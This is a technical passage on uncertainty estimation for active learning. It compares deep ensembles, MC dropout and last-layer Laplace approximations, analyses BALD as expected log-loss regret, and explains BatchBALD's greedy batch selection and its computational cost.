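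The main drawback of ensembles is the extra training they need. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) points out that an ensemble of $N$ networks needs $N$ training runs in every round, while a single network with a Bayesian last layer needs one. Each lesion experiment by Gal and colleagues took 20 hours with one network, so five networks would take about 100 hours unless they trained in parallel. Projects therefore tend to use small ensembles, which limits the BALD score. With five networks, it can be at most 2.3 bits.

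The networks in an ensemble can also agree too much or too little. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) explains that the amount of disagreement depends on settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty on large weights. People usually choose these settings for accuracy, without considering disagreement. Too strong a penalty usually makes an ensemble overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Training each network on a different random resample of the data increases the disagreement.

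Heiss and colleagues correct a trained ensemble with two constants. If $f_m(x)$ is network $m$'s raw output, before its conversion to probabilities, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over all the networks, they replace $f_m(x)$ with

$$\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2\,f_m(x)}{c_1}.$$

Raising $c_1$ makes each network less confident, and raising $c_2$ moves their predictions further apart. Both constants are chosen to give the best probabilities on a labelled validation set. In the paper's tests on text classification, an ensemble of five networks corrected in this way could beat one of 50 with the usual single correction. The method was not designed for choosing which data to label, and it may be harder to use there because validation labels are scarce in the early rounds. Also, if all the networks give the same output for an image, no value of $c_2$ will separate them.

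### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way, with weights $\hat\theta$, and asks how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. Near the best-fitting weights,

$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\approx\log p(\hat\theta\mid\mathcal D)-\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior and measures its curvature. The right-hand side describes a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. It is narrow in directions where the fit gets worse quickly and wide in directions where the weights hardly matter.

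For a whole network, $H$ would be enormous, so the last-layer version applies the formula only to the final layer and keeps everything before it fixed. The final layer of a ResNet-18, a common image network, has 5,130 weights for ten classes, so $H$ still has about 26 million entries. For CIFAR-10, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses a Kronecker-factored version, which builds the large matrix from two much smaller ones. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it uses a diagonal version because resources were limited. The diagonal version ignores all correlations between weights.

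This method takes less compute than the others. It needs one training run and one curvature estimate, and the network computes each image's features only once, however many final layers we sample.

The fixed features are also its main weakness. If the earlier layers give a 1 with a long upstroke almost the same features as the 7s in the training set, every plausible final layer will classify it as a 7. The samples will then agree only because the features don't distinguish this 1 from a 7. The samples also stay around a single mode by construction.

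The curvature estimate can be poor at the start of active learning, when there are few labels. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) used BALD to select training data for models that handle both images and text, starting from ten labelled examples. Laplace did worse than the other Bayesian methods, including Bayesian versions of LoRA, and the suspected cause was a poor Hessian estimate from so little data.

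Choosing data by a deep network's epistemic score can give much worse results than choosing at random. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces. Choosing images by the last-layer Laplace model's own epistemic score, with one label for each image, gave that model an average error of 17.4 years, compared with 7.3 years for random choice.

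A last-layer Laplace approximation can also work reasonably well. *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses BALD to choose where in an image a person should give the next hint to a program that outlines objects. Samples from the approximation beat MC dropout and plain entropy on several measures, but the differences were small and entropy was sometimes better.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (*probly*, November 2026) and Paplhám and colleagues (July 2026) each benchmarked all of these methods on CIFAR-10. Both benchmarks used a ResNet-18, started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. The table shows each method's test accuracy, averaged over the rounds, when it chose images by its own epistemic score. Training details differed, so figures are comparable only within a column. The second column has two values for MC dropout because that benchmark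 tested two dropout rates.

| Method | November 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.843 | 0.831 |
| MC dropout | 0.817 | 0.777 and 0.786 |
| Laplace | 0.753 | 0.775 |
| Single network, random choice | 0.794 | 0.776 |

The deep ensemble was clearly best in both benchmarks. MC dropout did modestly better than random choice in one and almost no better in the other. Laplace was no better than random choice in the July benchmark and clearly worse in the November one. The benchmarks share much of their code and two of their researchers, so they are not fully independent.

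Hofman and colleagues conclude that the ensemble does better mainly because it is a stronger predictor. They also tested margin sampling, which picks the images where a network's top two classes are closest in probability. A single network using margin sampling scored 0.815, and an ensemble trained on randomly chosen images matched it. But the choice of images seems to matter too. When images are chosen at random, the ensemble scores about 0.02 higher than a single network, and selecting them instead adds nearly 0.03 to the ensemble's score.

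For image classification, an ensemble now looks like the best source of posterior samples if the project has enough compute to train several networks per round. Methods that need less compute may be worth trying first. In the November benchmark, a method that learns a distribution over the last layer's weights during training scored 0.824 with a single network. This suggests that Laplace did poorly more because it fits the distribution after training than because it restricts the distribution to the last layer.

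A better source of samples does not necessarily make BALD the best rule. The ensemble scored 0.843 whether Hofman and colleagues used its epistemic or its total uncertainty, and MC dropout's score was also the same with either measure. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, so there may be little aleatoric uncertainty to subtract. On an artificial dataset of numerical measurements, using ensembles, MC dropout or Laplace to choose by epistemic uncertainty did worse than choosing at random.

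BALD's score, mutual information, may be part of the problem. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, found that a score based only on disagreement about the most likely class consistently beat mutual information in active learning. This alternative score is zero whenever all the sampled models favour the same class, however much their confidence varies. When Paplhám and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, Laplace improved from 0.775 to 0.793, while the ensemble gained only 0.003.

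It is still unclear how much a better approximation of the posterior would help. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used generative models that give exact class probabilities, so it could calculate how far a network's prediction was from the truth. On small ImageNet pictures, choosing images by this exact epistemic error consistently beat both random choice and maximum entropy, which suggests that poor estimates limit the usual methods. Paplhám and colleagues ran a similar test on seven image collections, using the votes of several annotators as the true probabilities. Choosing by the true epistemic error did about as well as random choice or worse, except on the age-estimation task, where it did better.

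## What the epistemic term measures

When Paplhám and colleagues chose images to label by the true epistemic error, they did no better than random choice on most of their datasets. This is surprising because people usually read the BALD score as the part of a model's uncertainty that more labels would remove. On that reading, a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty should choose excellent labels. Explaining the result requires knowing exactly what the score estimates.

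### BALD as expected regret

Suppose the true label probabilities for an image are $p$ and the model predicts $q$. Under log loss, the model pays $-\log_2 q(y)$ bits when the label turns out to be $y$, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Its expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[-\log_2 q(y)\big]=\mathrm H[p]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Even someone who knew $p$ would incur the first part. The second part, the regret, is the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction. It is zero only when $q=p$.

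A model cannot compute its own regret, because it does not know $p$. But a Bayesian model can compute the regret it should expect, by treating each plausible setting of the parameters in turn as the truth and averaging:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\big)\big]
&=-\mathbb E_{\theta}\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\log_2 p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\mathrm H[y\mid x,\theta]\big]\\
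&=\mathrm H[y\mid x,\mathcal D]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\mathrm H[y\mid x,\theta]\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because averaging $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ over the posterior gives the model's prediction, which turns the sum into the predictive entropy. The result is the BALD score, so for an exact Bayesian model, BALD equals the posterior expectation of the log-loss regret.

For the two coins in the drawer, the predicted probability of heads before any toss is 3/4. The regret of that prediction is 0.21 bits if the coin is fair and 0.42 bits if it has two heads. The average is 0.31 bits, the same as before, but neither coin has a regret of 0.31. Similarly, the score is right on average over the possibilities, weighted by the model's probabilities, but it can be wrong for any particular image.

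The identity also depends on the loss. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of an image that is a cat with probability 0.9, to which the model assigns a probability of only 0.55. The log-loss regret is 0.42 bits. Under zero-one loss, which counts only whether the top choice is right, the regret is zero because "cat" is the model's top choice. In regression with squared loss, the expected regret is the posterior variance of the predicted mean.

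### When the posterior or the model class is wrong

With an approximate posterior, the same calculation gives the average regret over the samples we have. The dropout samples for the crisp digit all gave a 7 at least 97% probability, and the BALD score was about 0.003 bits. If the digit is really a 1, and every annotator would say so, the true regret is 5.8 bits. The score misses nearly all of that regret because every sample gives a 1 a low probability.

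A wrong model class causes a similar failure even when the posterior is exact. Suppose the coin we draw from the drawer is bent and lands heads 80% of the time, but our model allows only a fair coin and a two-headed one. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, which leaves all the posterior probability on the fair coin. From then on the BALD score is zero, but the prediction of 50% still has a regret of 0.28 bits. MacKay worried that candidates could score too high when every available model is wrong, but they can also score too low, as they do here.

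### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the usual account fails even with an exact posterior and a correct model. The argument rests on a small example with two kinds of input, 0 and 1, and a hidden coin toss. Labels at input 0 are random and independent of the toss, while every label at input 1 equals the toss. All the training data come from input 0, and we want to predict the label at input 1.

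This training data contains no information about the hidden toss, so the mutual information at input 1 stays at 1 bit however much we collect. None of that bit is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the hidden toss could predict the label perfectly. A single label from input 1 would remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be both the mutual-information term and the part that vanishes with more training data.

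One could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. Young accepts that this reply saves the definition, but notes that it makes reducibility depend on which data we can collect. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the current source would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

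I think the example is a weaker objection to BALD than the title suggests. If the pool contains input 1, BALD scores it at 1 bit and every copy of input 0 at zero, so it selects the right input to label. Random choice would do badly here, because Young shows that when only a small fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from input 1, $n$ random samples achieve almost nothing unless $\eta$ is at least roughly $1/n$. The objection does apply when the pool lacks the kind of input the model will receive in use. High uncertainty on those inputs is then a reason to look for another source of data, since labelling more of the pool will not help.

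Young's results on ensembles are more troubling for BALD in practice. In a noisy version of the example, labels at input 1 match the hidden toss 90% of the time, and the true epistemic term is 0.53 bits. Young trained eight small networks on this problem, and their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Correct posterior samples would split into two groups, one predicting 0.9 and the other 0.1. But predicting 0.5 minimizes expected log loss when the hidden toss is unknown, so all the well-trained networks learned to predict 0.5.

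That result applies to networks trained over many simulated versions of a problem, where they can converge on a single best prediction. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on one fixed dataset, is closer to Young's other case, a linear model with more parameters than data points. Many settings of that model's weights fit the data perfectly, and the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the initial random weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the apparent uncertainty, even though the data are the same. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only suggestive, but it agrees with Heiss and colleagues' observation that an ensemble's disagreement depends on its training settings.

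### Objections to entropy and mutual information

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that conditional entropy and mutual information behave incoherently as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, despite their appeal in information theory. They also doubt that total uncertainty should be the sum of these two parts, and they report experiments on several computer vision tasks that support these concerns.

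Mutual information can give results that look odd. Suppose we know nothing about one coin's bias, so every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, while a second coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. The prediction is 50/50 for each coin, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each. The epistemic term is 0.28 bits for the first coin and the full 1 bit for the second, even though we arguably know less about the first.

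This is hard to defend as a measure of general ignorance, but it correctly measures how much the next toss will tell us, because one toss settles the second case and leaves the first mostly open. BALD only needs the measure to be right in this narrower sense, so the example is a stronger argument against calling the score "epistemic uncertainty" than against using it to choose which data to label.

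In December 2025, Hofman and colleagues proposed a broader definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the amount by which the model could expect to reduce its loss if it were told the true label probabilities. The loss can be any proper scoring rule, meaning any loss that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting honest probabilities. Log loss gives mutual information and other losses give other measures, so the search for one correct measure becomes a choice of loss. The definition does not really answer the doubt about adding the epistemic and aleatoric parts together, because it defines the epistemic part as the total minus the aleatoric part, which guarantees that they add up.

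### When the two estimates rise and fall together

A different objection is that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates real networks produce may not measure different things. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on tasks such as detecting unfamiliar images and estimating label noise. On standard benchmarks, they found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two learned estimates, where 1 means that both scores put the images in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. They concluded that the two estimates captured the same notion of uncertainty.

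If so, subtracting the aleatoric term would hardly change which images BALD picks. This would be consistent with the small differences between BALD and maximum entropy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities are correlated too. They used CIFAR-10H, which provides labels from about fifty people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and treated each class's share of the votes as its true probability. The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87. A network tends to make its worst errors on images that people also find hard, so good estimates of the two quantities should be correlated. Two of the estimated correlations were close to 0.87, with 0.77 for the deep ensemble and 0.92 for last-layer Laplace.

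The reply shows that a high correlation does not prove failure, but other results in the same paper suggest that the methods don't separate the two parts well. On a set of pig photographs and a set of tree photographs, ranking the images by true error gives a clearly different order from ranking them by true regret, so separate estimates should be most useful there. Paplhám and colleagues used each method's estimates to decide when a model should decline to predict, with limits on both its total error and its regret, and measured how far each decision rule fell short of the ideal one. Combining a method's two estimates typically reduced the shortfall by only 4% on the pigs and 9% on the trees, compared with using the better single score.

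### Matching the measure to the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that we should define uncertainty by the decision it informs. This partly supports BALD, which is by definition the best possible score if the aim is to learn as much as possible about the parameters from one label and the posterior is exact. But the goal is usually accurate prediction, which may call for a different score.

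Hofman and colleagues studied three such decisions. They proved that a model that may decline to predict should do so where the expected loss is highest, which means using total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part. Mutual information worked best for detecting unfamiliar images. With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, it gave a random image from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, a higher score than a familiar image 86% of the time. A measure based on zero-one loss did so 76% of the time.

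For active learning, the zero-one measure came out ahead. It is the score based on disagreement about the top class, and its formula is

$$\mathbb E_{\theta}\Big[\max_c\,p(c\mid x,\theta)-p(\hat c\mid x,\theta)\Big],$$

where $\hat c$ is the top class of the averaged prediction. Each term asks how much accuracy we would lose by predicting $\hat c$ if $\theta$ were the truth. In the earlier table, example B gets a score of 0.49 and example C gets zero.

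The experiments used MC dropout on MNIST and on medical image collections such as BloodMNIST, with 50 rounds of labelling and three repetitions. On MNIST, each round added 100 images. Hofman and colleagues explain the result by noting that test accuracy depends only on the model's top-ranked class, so a label that changes only the model's confidence does little to improve accuracy.

This makes sense, but the advantage of the zero-one measure may not be large in general. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark by Paplhám and colleagues, switching to it from mutual information improved seven methods, most of them by less than 0.01 in average accuracy, and made two worse. The zero-one measure also gives a score of zero to every image for which all the samples agree on the top class. If that is most of the pool, the ranking among those images is arbitrary.

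### Ranking fourteen methods by regret

If different decisions call for different scores, a method that does well in active learning may estimate regret poorly. Paplhám and colleagues tested this with fourteen methods. They used CIFAR-10H, APPA-REAL (faces with several people's guesses at each person's age), and eight real image collections from the DCIC suite, which cover subjects such as plankton and microscopy. These datasets all have repeated human labels, so the researchers could calculate the regret at each test image.

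In the regret test, each method's epistemic score decides which images the model should decline first. The researchers measured the average regret on the images that remained, over every possible cut-off, and adjusted the result so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. Here is how some of the methods ranked on CIFAR-10H, with 1 the best and 14 the worst:

| Method | Active learning | Regret (log loss) | Detecting similar but unfamiliar images |
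|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Evidential network | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| MC dropout (rate 0.1) | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Laplace (last layer) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Mean-field variational network | 14 | 4 | 9 |

An evidential network is a single network that outputs a distribution over label probabilities. A mean-field variational network fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. Mukhoti and colleagues used the feature density score successfully on Dirty-MNIST. Here it was one of the best scores for detecting unfamiliar images but one of the worst for choosing which data to label.

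The rank correlation between active learning and the regret test was 0.18 over all fourteen methods. With so few methods, anything below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Noise in the tests is not a good explanation for the low correlation, because repeating either test with a different random seed gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.89 for active learning and 0.93 for regret. The median correlation between the two tests was −0.06 on the DCIC collections and −0.08 on APPA-REAL.

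The choice of loss also affects how the methods rank. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings by regret under two different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. The regret test measures how well a method orders its own mistakes, regardless of how good its predictions are. The evidential network had the best ordering, but before the adjustment its remaining regret was the largest of all fourteen methods.

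Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 active learning runs that trained the same network and differed only in how they chose images. Runs with higher accuracy tended to have lower average regret, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between accuracy and how well the epistemic score located the regret was only 0.17. Success in active learning is therefore weak evidence that a method's epistemic score shows where its regret is high.

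The two tests differ because regret describes the current model's error at one image, while the value of a label depends on how much it would improve the retrained model everywhere else. Expected error reduction tries to measure that improvement directly. Paplhám and colleagues also built an artificial regression problem where they knew the true function, the noise and the exact posterior. They took the 20% of inputs ranked highest by each of three ideal scores: BALD, true regret and expected error reduction. Any two of these selections shared at most 35% of their combined inputs. Approximation error cannot explain the low overlap, because the scores were exact.

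### Choosing labels by the true regret

DCIC and APPA-REAL had votes for the pool images too, so Paplhám and colleagues could use the true regret to choose which images to label. One DCIC collection was too small for this. On most of the others, they started with 500 labelled images and added 500 in each of eight rounds.

When each chosen image came with one label, choosing by the true regret lowered average accuracy by between 1.0% and 7.4% compared with random choice on six of the seven collections, and raised it by 0.5% on the seventh. When each image came with all its votes, average accuracy stayed within 3% of random choice on every collection. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy or Laplace's epistemic estimate, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On a collection of turkey photographs, with one label per image, average accuracy was 81.7% with random choice,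 80.9% with the true regret and 84.3% with Laplace's epistemic estimate, which is supposed to estimate the true regret.

High regret on ambiguous images may be part of the reason. Suppose people are evenly split between a 1 and a 7 on a smudge, but the network is 99% sure it is a 7. The regret is 2.3 bits, so the image ranks near the top. But a single label will be either "1" or "7", and neither teaches the network to predict 50/50. This would also explain why the true regret did worse with one label than with all the votes.

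*Beyond the Loss Curve*, from February 2026, seems to contradict this. It used the same quantity, but on artificial images whose exact label probabilities came from a generative model for each class. On 64-pixel ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, choosing images by their exact regret reached moderate accuracy with 47.8% fewer labels than choosing by maximum entropy. With the same number of labels, the gain in accuracy was 1.6 times as large.

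The paper attributes this to separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. I doubt that this is the main reason, because these images have so little aleatoric uncertainty that a perfect classifier would get only 4% of them wrong. When the true label is nearly certain, the regret is close to $-\log_2 q(y)$ for the correct label $y$. Choosing by exact regret then means using the true labels to pick the images that the network gets most badly wrong. Entropy cannot find confident mistakes, and neither can BALD if all its samples make the same mistake.

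Both results can be true, because labeling a badly predicted image is useful only if the label improves predictions on other images. In the artificial world, each image comes from the same smooth distribution as the test images, so correcting one mistake probably corrects others. In a real collection, the worst-predicted images may include disputed, damaged or unusual ones whose labels do little to improve other predictions.

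The two studies also measured success differently. Paplhám and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the rounds, so a slow start lowered the score. After the last round, choosing by true regret gave higher accuracy than random choice on five of the seven DCIC collections, even with one label per image. *Beyond the Loss Curve* found a similar pattern on artificial animal faces, where accuracy fell at first under exact regret and then recovered. True regret may therefore choose images that are too hard for a model trained on few labels but useful later.

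No one has tested these explanations by running both kinds of data through the same procedure, and *Beyond the Loss Curve* gives few details of its labelling rounds. The paper presents exact epistemic uncertainty as an upper limit on what uncertainty-based selection can achieve. That does not hold in general, because ordinary scores did better in the DCIC results. Those results do not show that BALD would fail with an exact posterior, because BALD averages the regret over plausible models instead of using the one true answer. Batch size may also have hurt. If a network gets one kind of image wrong, the 500 images with the highest regret can include hundreds of that kind when a few would have been enough.

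## Choosing a batch jointly with BatchBALD

Like the images with the highest regret, those with the highest BALD scores can be very similar. For the 2019 blog post *Human in the Loop*, the Oxford research group OATML trained a digit classifier to 90% accuracy and calculated BALD scores for 1,000 random MNIST images. Most of the highest-scoring images were 8s. After the first few 8s, the rest would probably teach the model less than other digits would, but their scores can't fall until the model trains on the new labels.

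### Counting the same information twice

Taking the $b$ examples with the highest scores is the same as choosing the batch with the largest sum of BALD scores,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathrm I[y_i;\theta\mid x_i,\mathcal D].$$

The sum correctly measures the information in the whole batch only if no two labels give overlapping information. In the earlier table, four posterior samples give example B a positive label with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Suppose the pool also contains an exact copy of B, called B′, and a different example, D, for which the same samples give probabilities 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. All three examples have a BALD score of 0.92 bits.

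The label of B tells us, almost for certain, whether the right model is one of the first two samples or one of the last two. The label of B′ answers the same question again. The label of D separates the first and third samples from the second and fourth, so B and D together nearly identify a single sample. The sum of BALD scores is the same for both pairs, but the information they actually provide is very different:

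| Batch | Sum of BALD scores (bits) | Joint information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| B and B′ | 1.84 | 0.98 |
| B and D | 1.84 | 1.84 |

If D's probabilities were slightly less extreme, at 0.98 and 0.02, its BALD score would drop to 0.86. B and B′ would then have the two highest scores, and choosing them would give us 0.98 bits when 1.78 were available.

### The joint score

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proposed a remedy in *BatchBALD*. Their score is the mutual information between all the unknown labels of a batch, taken together, and the parameters. If $Y$ stands for the whole list of labels $y_1,\dots,y_b$ and $X$ for the list of their inputs, the score is

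$$\mathrm I[Y;\theta\mid X,\mathcal D]=\mathrm H[Y\mid X,\mathcal D]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\mathrm H[Y\mid X,\theta]\big].$$

This is the BALD formula with a list of labels in place of one label. For a batch of one, the BatchBALD and BALD scores are identical.

BatchBALD can never exceed the sum of the BALD scores. Leaving out the inputs and $\mathcal D$ to save space, the proof takes three lines:

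$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm I[y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta]&=\mathrm H[y_1,\dots,y_b]-\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm H[y_1,\dots,y_b\mid\theta]\big]\\
&=\mathrm H[y_1,\dots,y_b]-\sum_{i}\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm H[y_i\mid\theta]\big]\\
&\le\sum_{i}\mathrm H[y_i]-\sum_{i}\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm H[y_i\mid\theta]\big]=\sum_i\mathrm I[y_i;\theta].
\end{aligned}$$

In the second line, we assume that the labels are independent once the parameters are fixed, so their entropies add. The third line holds because the joint entropy of several labels is at most the sum of their separate entropies, since knowing one label cannot increase the average uncertainty about the next.

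The two sides are equal when the labels are independent under the averaged prediction, as they are for B and D. Otherwise the sum of the individual scores overcounts by $\sum_i\mathrm H[y_i]-\mathrm H[y_1,\dots,y_b]$, which *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) identifies as the total correlation of the labels.

We can check the figure for B and B′. The labels are both positive with probability 0.4901, the average of $0.99^2$ and $0.01^2$, and both negative with the same probability. Each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.0099. The entropy of the pair is 1.14 bits. Subtracting two aleatoric terms of 0.08 bits each leaves 0.98 bits, so the total correlation is 0.86 bits.

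The copy still adds 0.06 bits because each sample gives the opposite label a 1% chance, so the first label could be a fluke and a second helps check it. A copy adds much more when labels are noisier. If the four samples gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, one label would provide 0.12 bits and two would provide 0.22, so the second would add over four-fifths as much as the first.

*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD chose the same location twice in a noisy test problem, and attributes this to a failure to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But labelling a noisy input twice is a sensible way to learn if the second label is a fresh draw, for example from another annotator. If the second label just repeats the first, as it probably would if one person labelled two copies of the same ambiguous image,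 the labels are not independent given the parameters, and BatchBALD overestimates what the copy will add.

### Building the batch greedily

Scoring every possible batch is out of the question. With 60,000 images in the pool, there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose ten. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal therefore build the batch one example at a time:

1. Start with an empty batch.
2. For every example still in the pool, calculate the BatchBALD score of the current batch with that example added.
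3. Add the example that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has $b$ examples.

For ten images this takes about 600,000 joint scores. The first choice is simply the example with the highest BALD score. After that, if $A$ is the batch so far, adding an example with label $y$ raises the score by

$$\mathrm H[y\mid y_A]-\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mathrm H[y\mid\theta]\big],$$

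where $y_A$ stands for the labels of the examples already in $A$. This is the BALD formula again, except that the first term now measures the uncertainty that would remain if we knew those labels. Once B is in the batch, that term is 0.14 bits for B′ and still 1 bit for D. Their gains are 0.06 and 0.92, so the greedy method adds D.

The formula also shows why the greedy method cannot do too badly. As the batch grows, the first term never increases and the second stays the same, so an example never adds more to a large batch than to a smaller one contained in it. Functions with these diminishing returns are called submodular. BatchBALD also never decreases when we add an example, because each gain is a mutual information, which cannot be negative.

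Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that for any such function, starting from zero for the empty set, the greedy method reaches at least $1-1/e$ of the best possible value, or about 63%. The lecture notes *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* give the argument step by step. Suppose the best batch of size $b$ scores $F^*$ and our current batch scores $F$. Adding all $b$ examples of the best batch to ours would give a score of at least $F^*$. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least $F^*-F$, so at least one of them has a gain of $(F^*-F)/b$ or more. The greedy method picks the largest gain available, so each step closes at least $1/b$ of the remaining gap. After $b$ steps the gap is at most

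$$\left(1-\frac1b\right)^{b}F^*<\frac1e\,F^*.$$

For a batch of ten, the guarantee is slightly better, at 65%.

Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better constant than $1-1/e$ for this kind of problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also showed that diminishing returns can fail without the independence assumption. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the hidden quantity is whether they land differently. One toss alone gives no information about it, but both together settle it, so the second toss adds more than the first. BatchBALD avoids this case because it assumes that the labels are independent once we know the parameters, whereas the two tosses are dependent once we know whether they differ.

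### Information and accuracy

The 63% guarantee applies to information, so the model may not reach 63% of the accuracy that the best batch would give. Accuracy doesn't always have diminishing returns. Suppose a model gives a test image of a 1 an 80% chance of being a 7. One new label might lower that to 60% and a second to 40%. Only the second label changes the model's answer, so all the gain in accuracy comes from it. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information for decisions is not submodular even in very simple models, because we may need several observations before changing our minds.

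Maximising information can still improve predictions greatly. Krause and Guestrin used the same greedy method to place temperature sensors in a research lab, treating the average temperatures of overlapping areas as the hidden quantities. They chose the sensors using five days of data and tested them on the next two. Five sensors chosen by information gain gave better temperature predictions than 20 chosen by joint entropy, which is the first term of the score without the second. Joint entropy tended to put sensors at the edges of the building, where their readings are hardest to predict from one another but part of their range is wasted.

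This result supports subtracting the second term, but it applies only partly to image classification. In the lab, the hidden quantities were the ones people wanted to predict. BatchBALD instead selects data for the information it gives about the model's parameters, and some of that information may matter little for the images the classifier will be used on.

### Possible labels and actual labels

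The greedy method picks the second example of a batch before the first has a label, so BatchBALD averages over the labels the first might receive. The model later trains on the actual labels, which can leave more or less to learn than expected.

The two coins in the drawer show both cases. The first toss provides 0.31 bits about which coin we hold. A second toss of the same coin adds 0.24 bits, averaged over the results of the first. If the first toss lands tails, we know that we hold the fair coin, and the second toss adds nothing. If it lands heads, the second toss adds 0.32 bits, slightly more than the first. Someone choosing one toss at a time could therefore stop after tails and test a different coin, which isn't possible when both tosses must be chosen in advance.

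*BatchBALD* argues that choosing points within a batch is at best as good as retraining after each label and then choosing by BALD. The argument uses an inequality under which the actual labels never leave more to learn than the possible labels would on average. The case of heads is a counterexample, although the inequality holds on average over the possible labels. The argument also assumes that training extracts all the information in the new labels, which a network with MC dropout, retrained from new random weights, can only approximate.

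### Calculating the joint entropy

The second term of BatchBALD is easy to calculate because it is the sum of the examples' separate aleatoric terms. The code documented in *Greedy algorithm and score computation* computes these terms once for the whole pool and reuses them.

The joint entropy takes more work. For $T$ posterior samples, the probability of one particular combination of labels is

$$\bar p(y_1,\dots,y_b)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{b}p_t(y_i).$$

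We multiply the probabilities within each sample, then average the products over the samples to get $\bar p$ for each combination of labels. Averaging first would make the labels look independent and hide all the overlap between them. The entropy is the sum of $-\bar p\log_2\bar p$ over all combinations. With $C$ possible labels and a batch of size $b$, there are $C^b$ combinations, which is 100,000 for five images of digits and ten billion for ten.

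Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The first $n-1$ examples stay fixed while we look for the $n$th, so we can store the probability that each posterior sample gives to each combination of their labels, and multiply this table by each candidate's probabilities. When the table gets too large, we can instead draw random combinations of labels for the examples already chosen, using the model's joint prediction, and sum exactly over only the candidate's labels. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal listed every combination for roughly the first four examples of a batch and used 10,000 random ones after that.

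Each MC dropout pass must also switch off the same units for every image in the pool. If we drew new dropout patterns for B′ and got the same four kinds of network in a different order, its probabilities could be 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01, the same as D's. The copy would then seem to add 0.92 bits. OATML tested this while choosing the tenth image of an MNIST batch, with 100 dropout passes. Changing the set of dropout patterns altered the scores more than changing the image did, so choosing with patterns that varied between images would have been little better than choosing at random.

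If $N$ is the size of the pool and $m$ the number of random combinations, the computation for a whole batch grows in proportion to

$$b\,C\cdot\min\{C^b,m\}\cdot N\,T.$$

BatchBALD takes about six trillion basic operations to choose ten images ($b$) from a pool of 60,000 ($N$), with ten classes ($C$), 100 posterior samples ($T$) and 10,000 random combinations. Ordinary BALD takes about $(b+T)N$ operations, or under seven million with the same settings. Finding the exact best batch would take on the order of $C^bN^bT$ operations.

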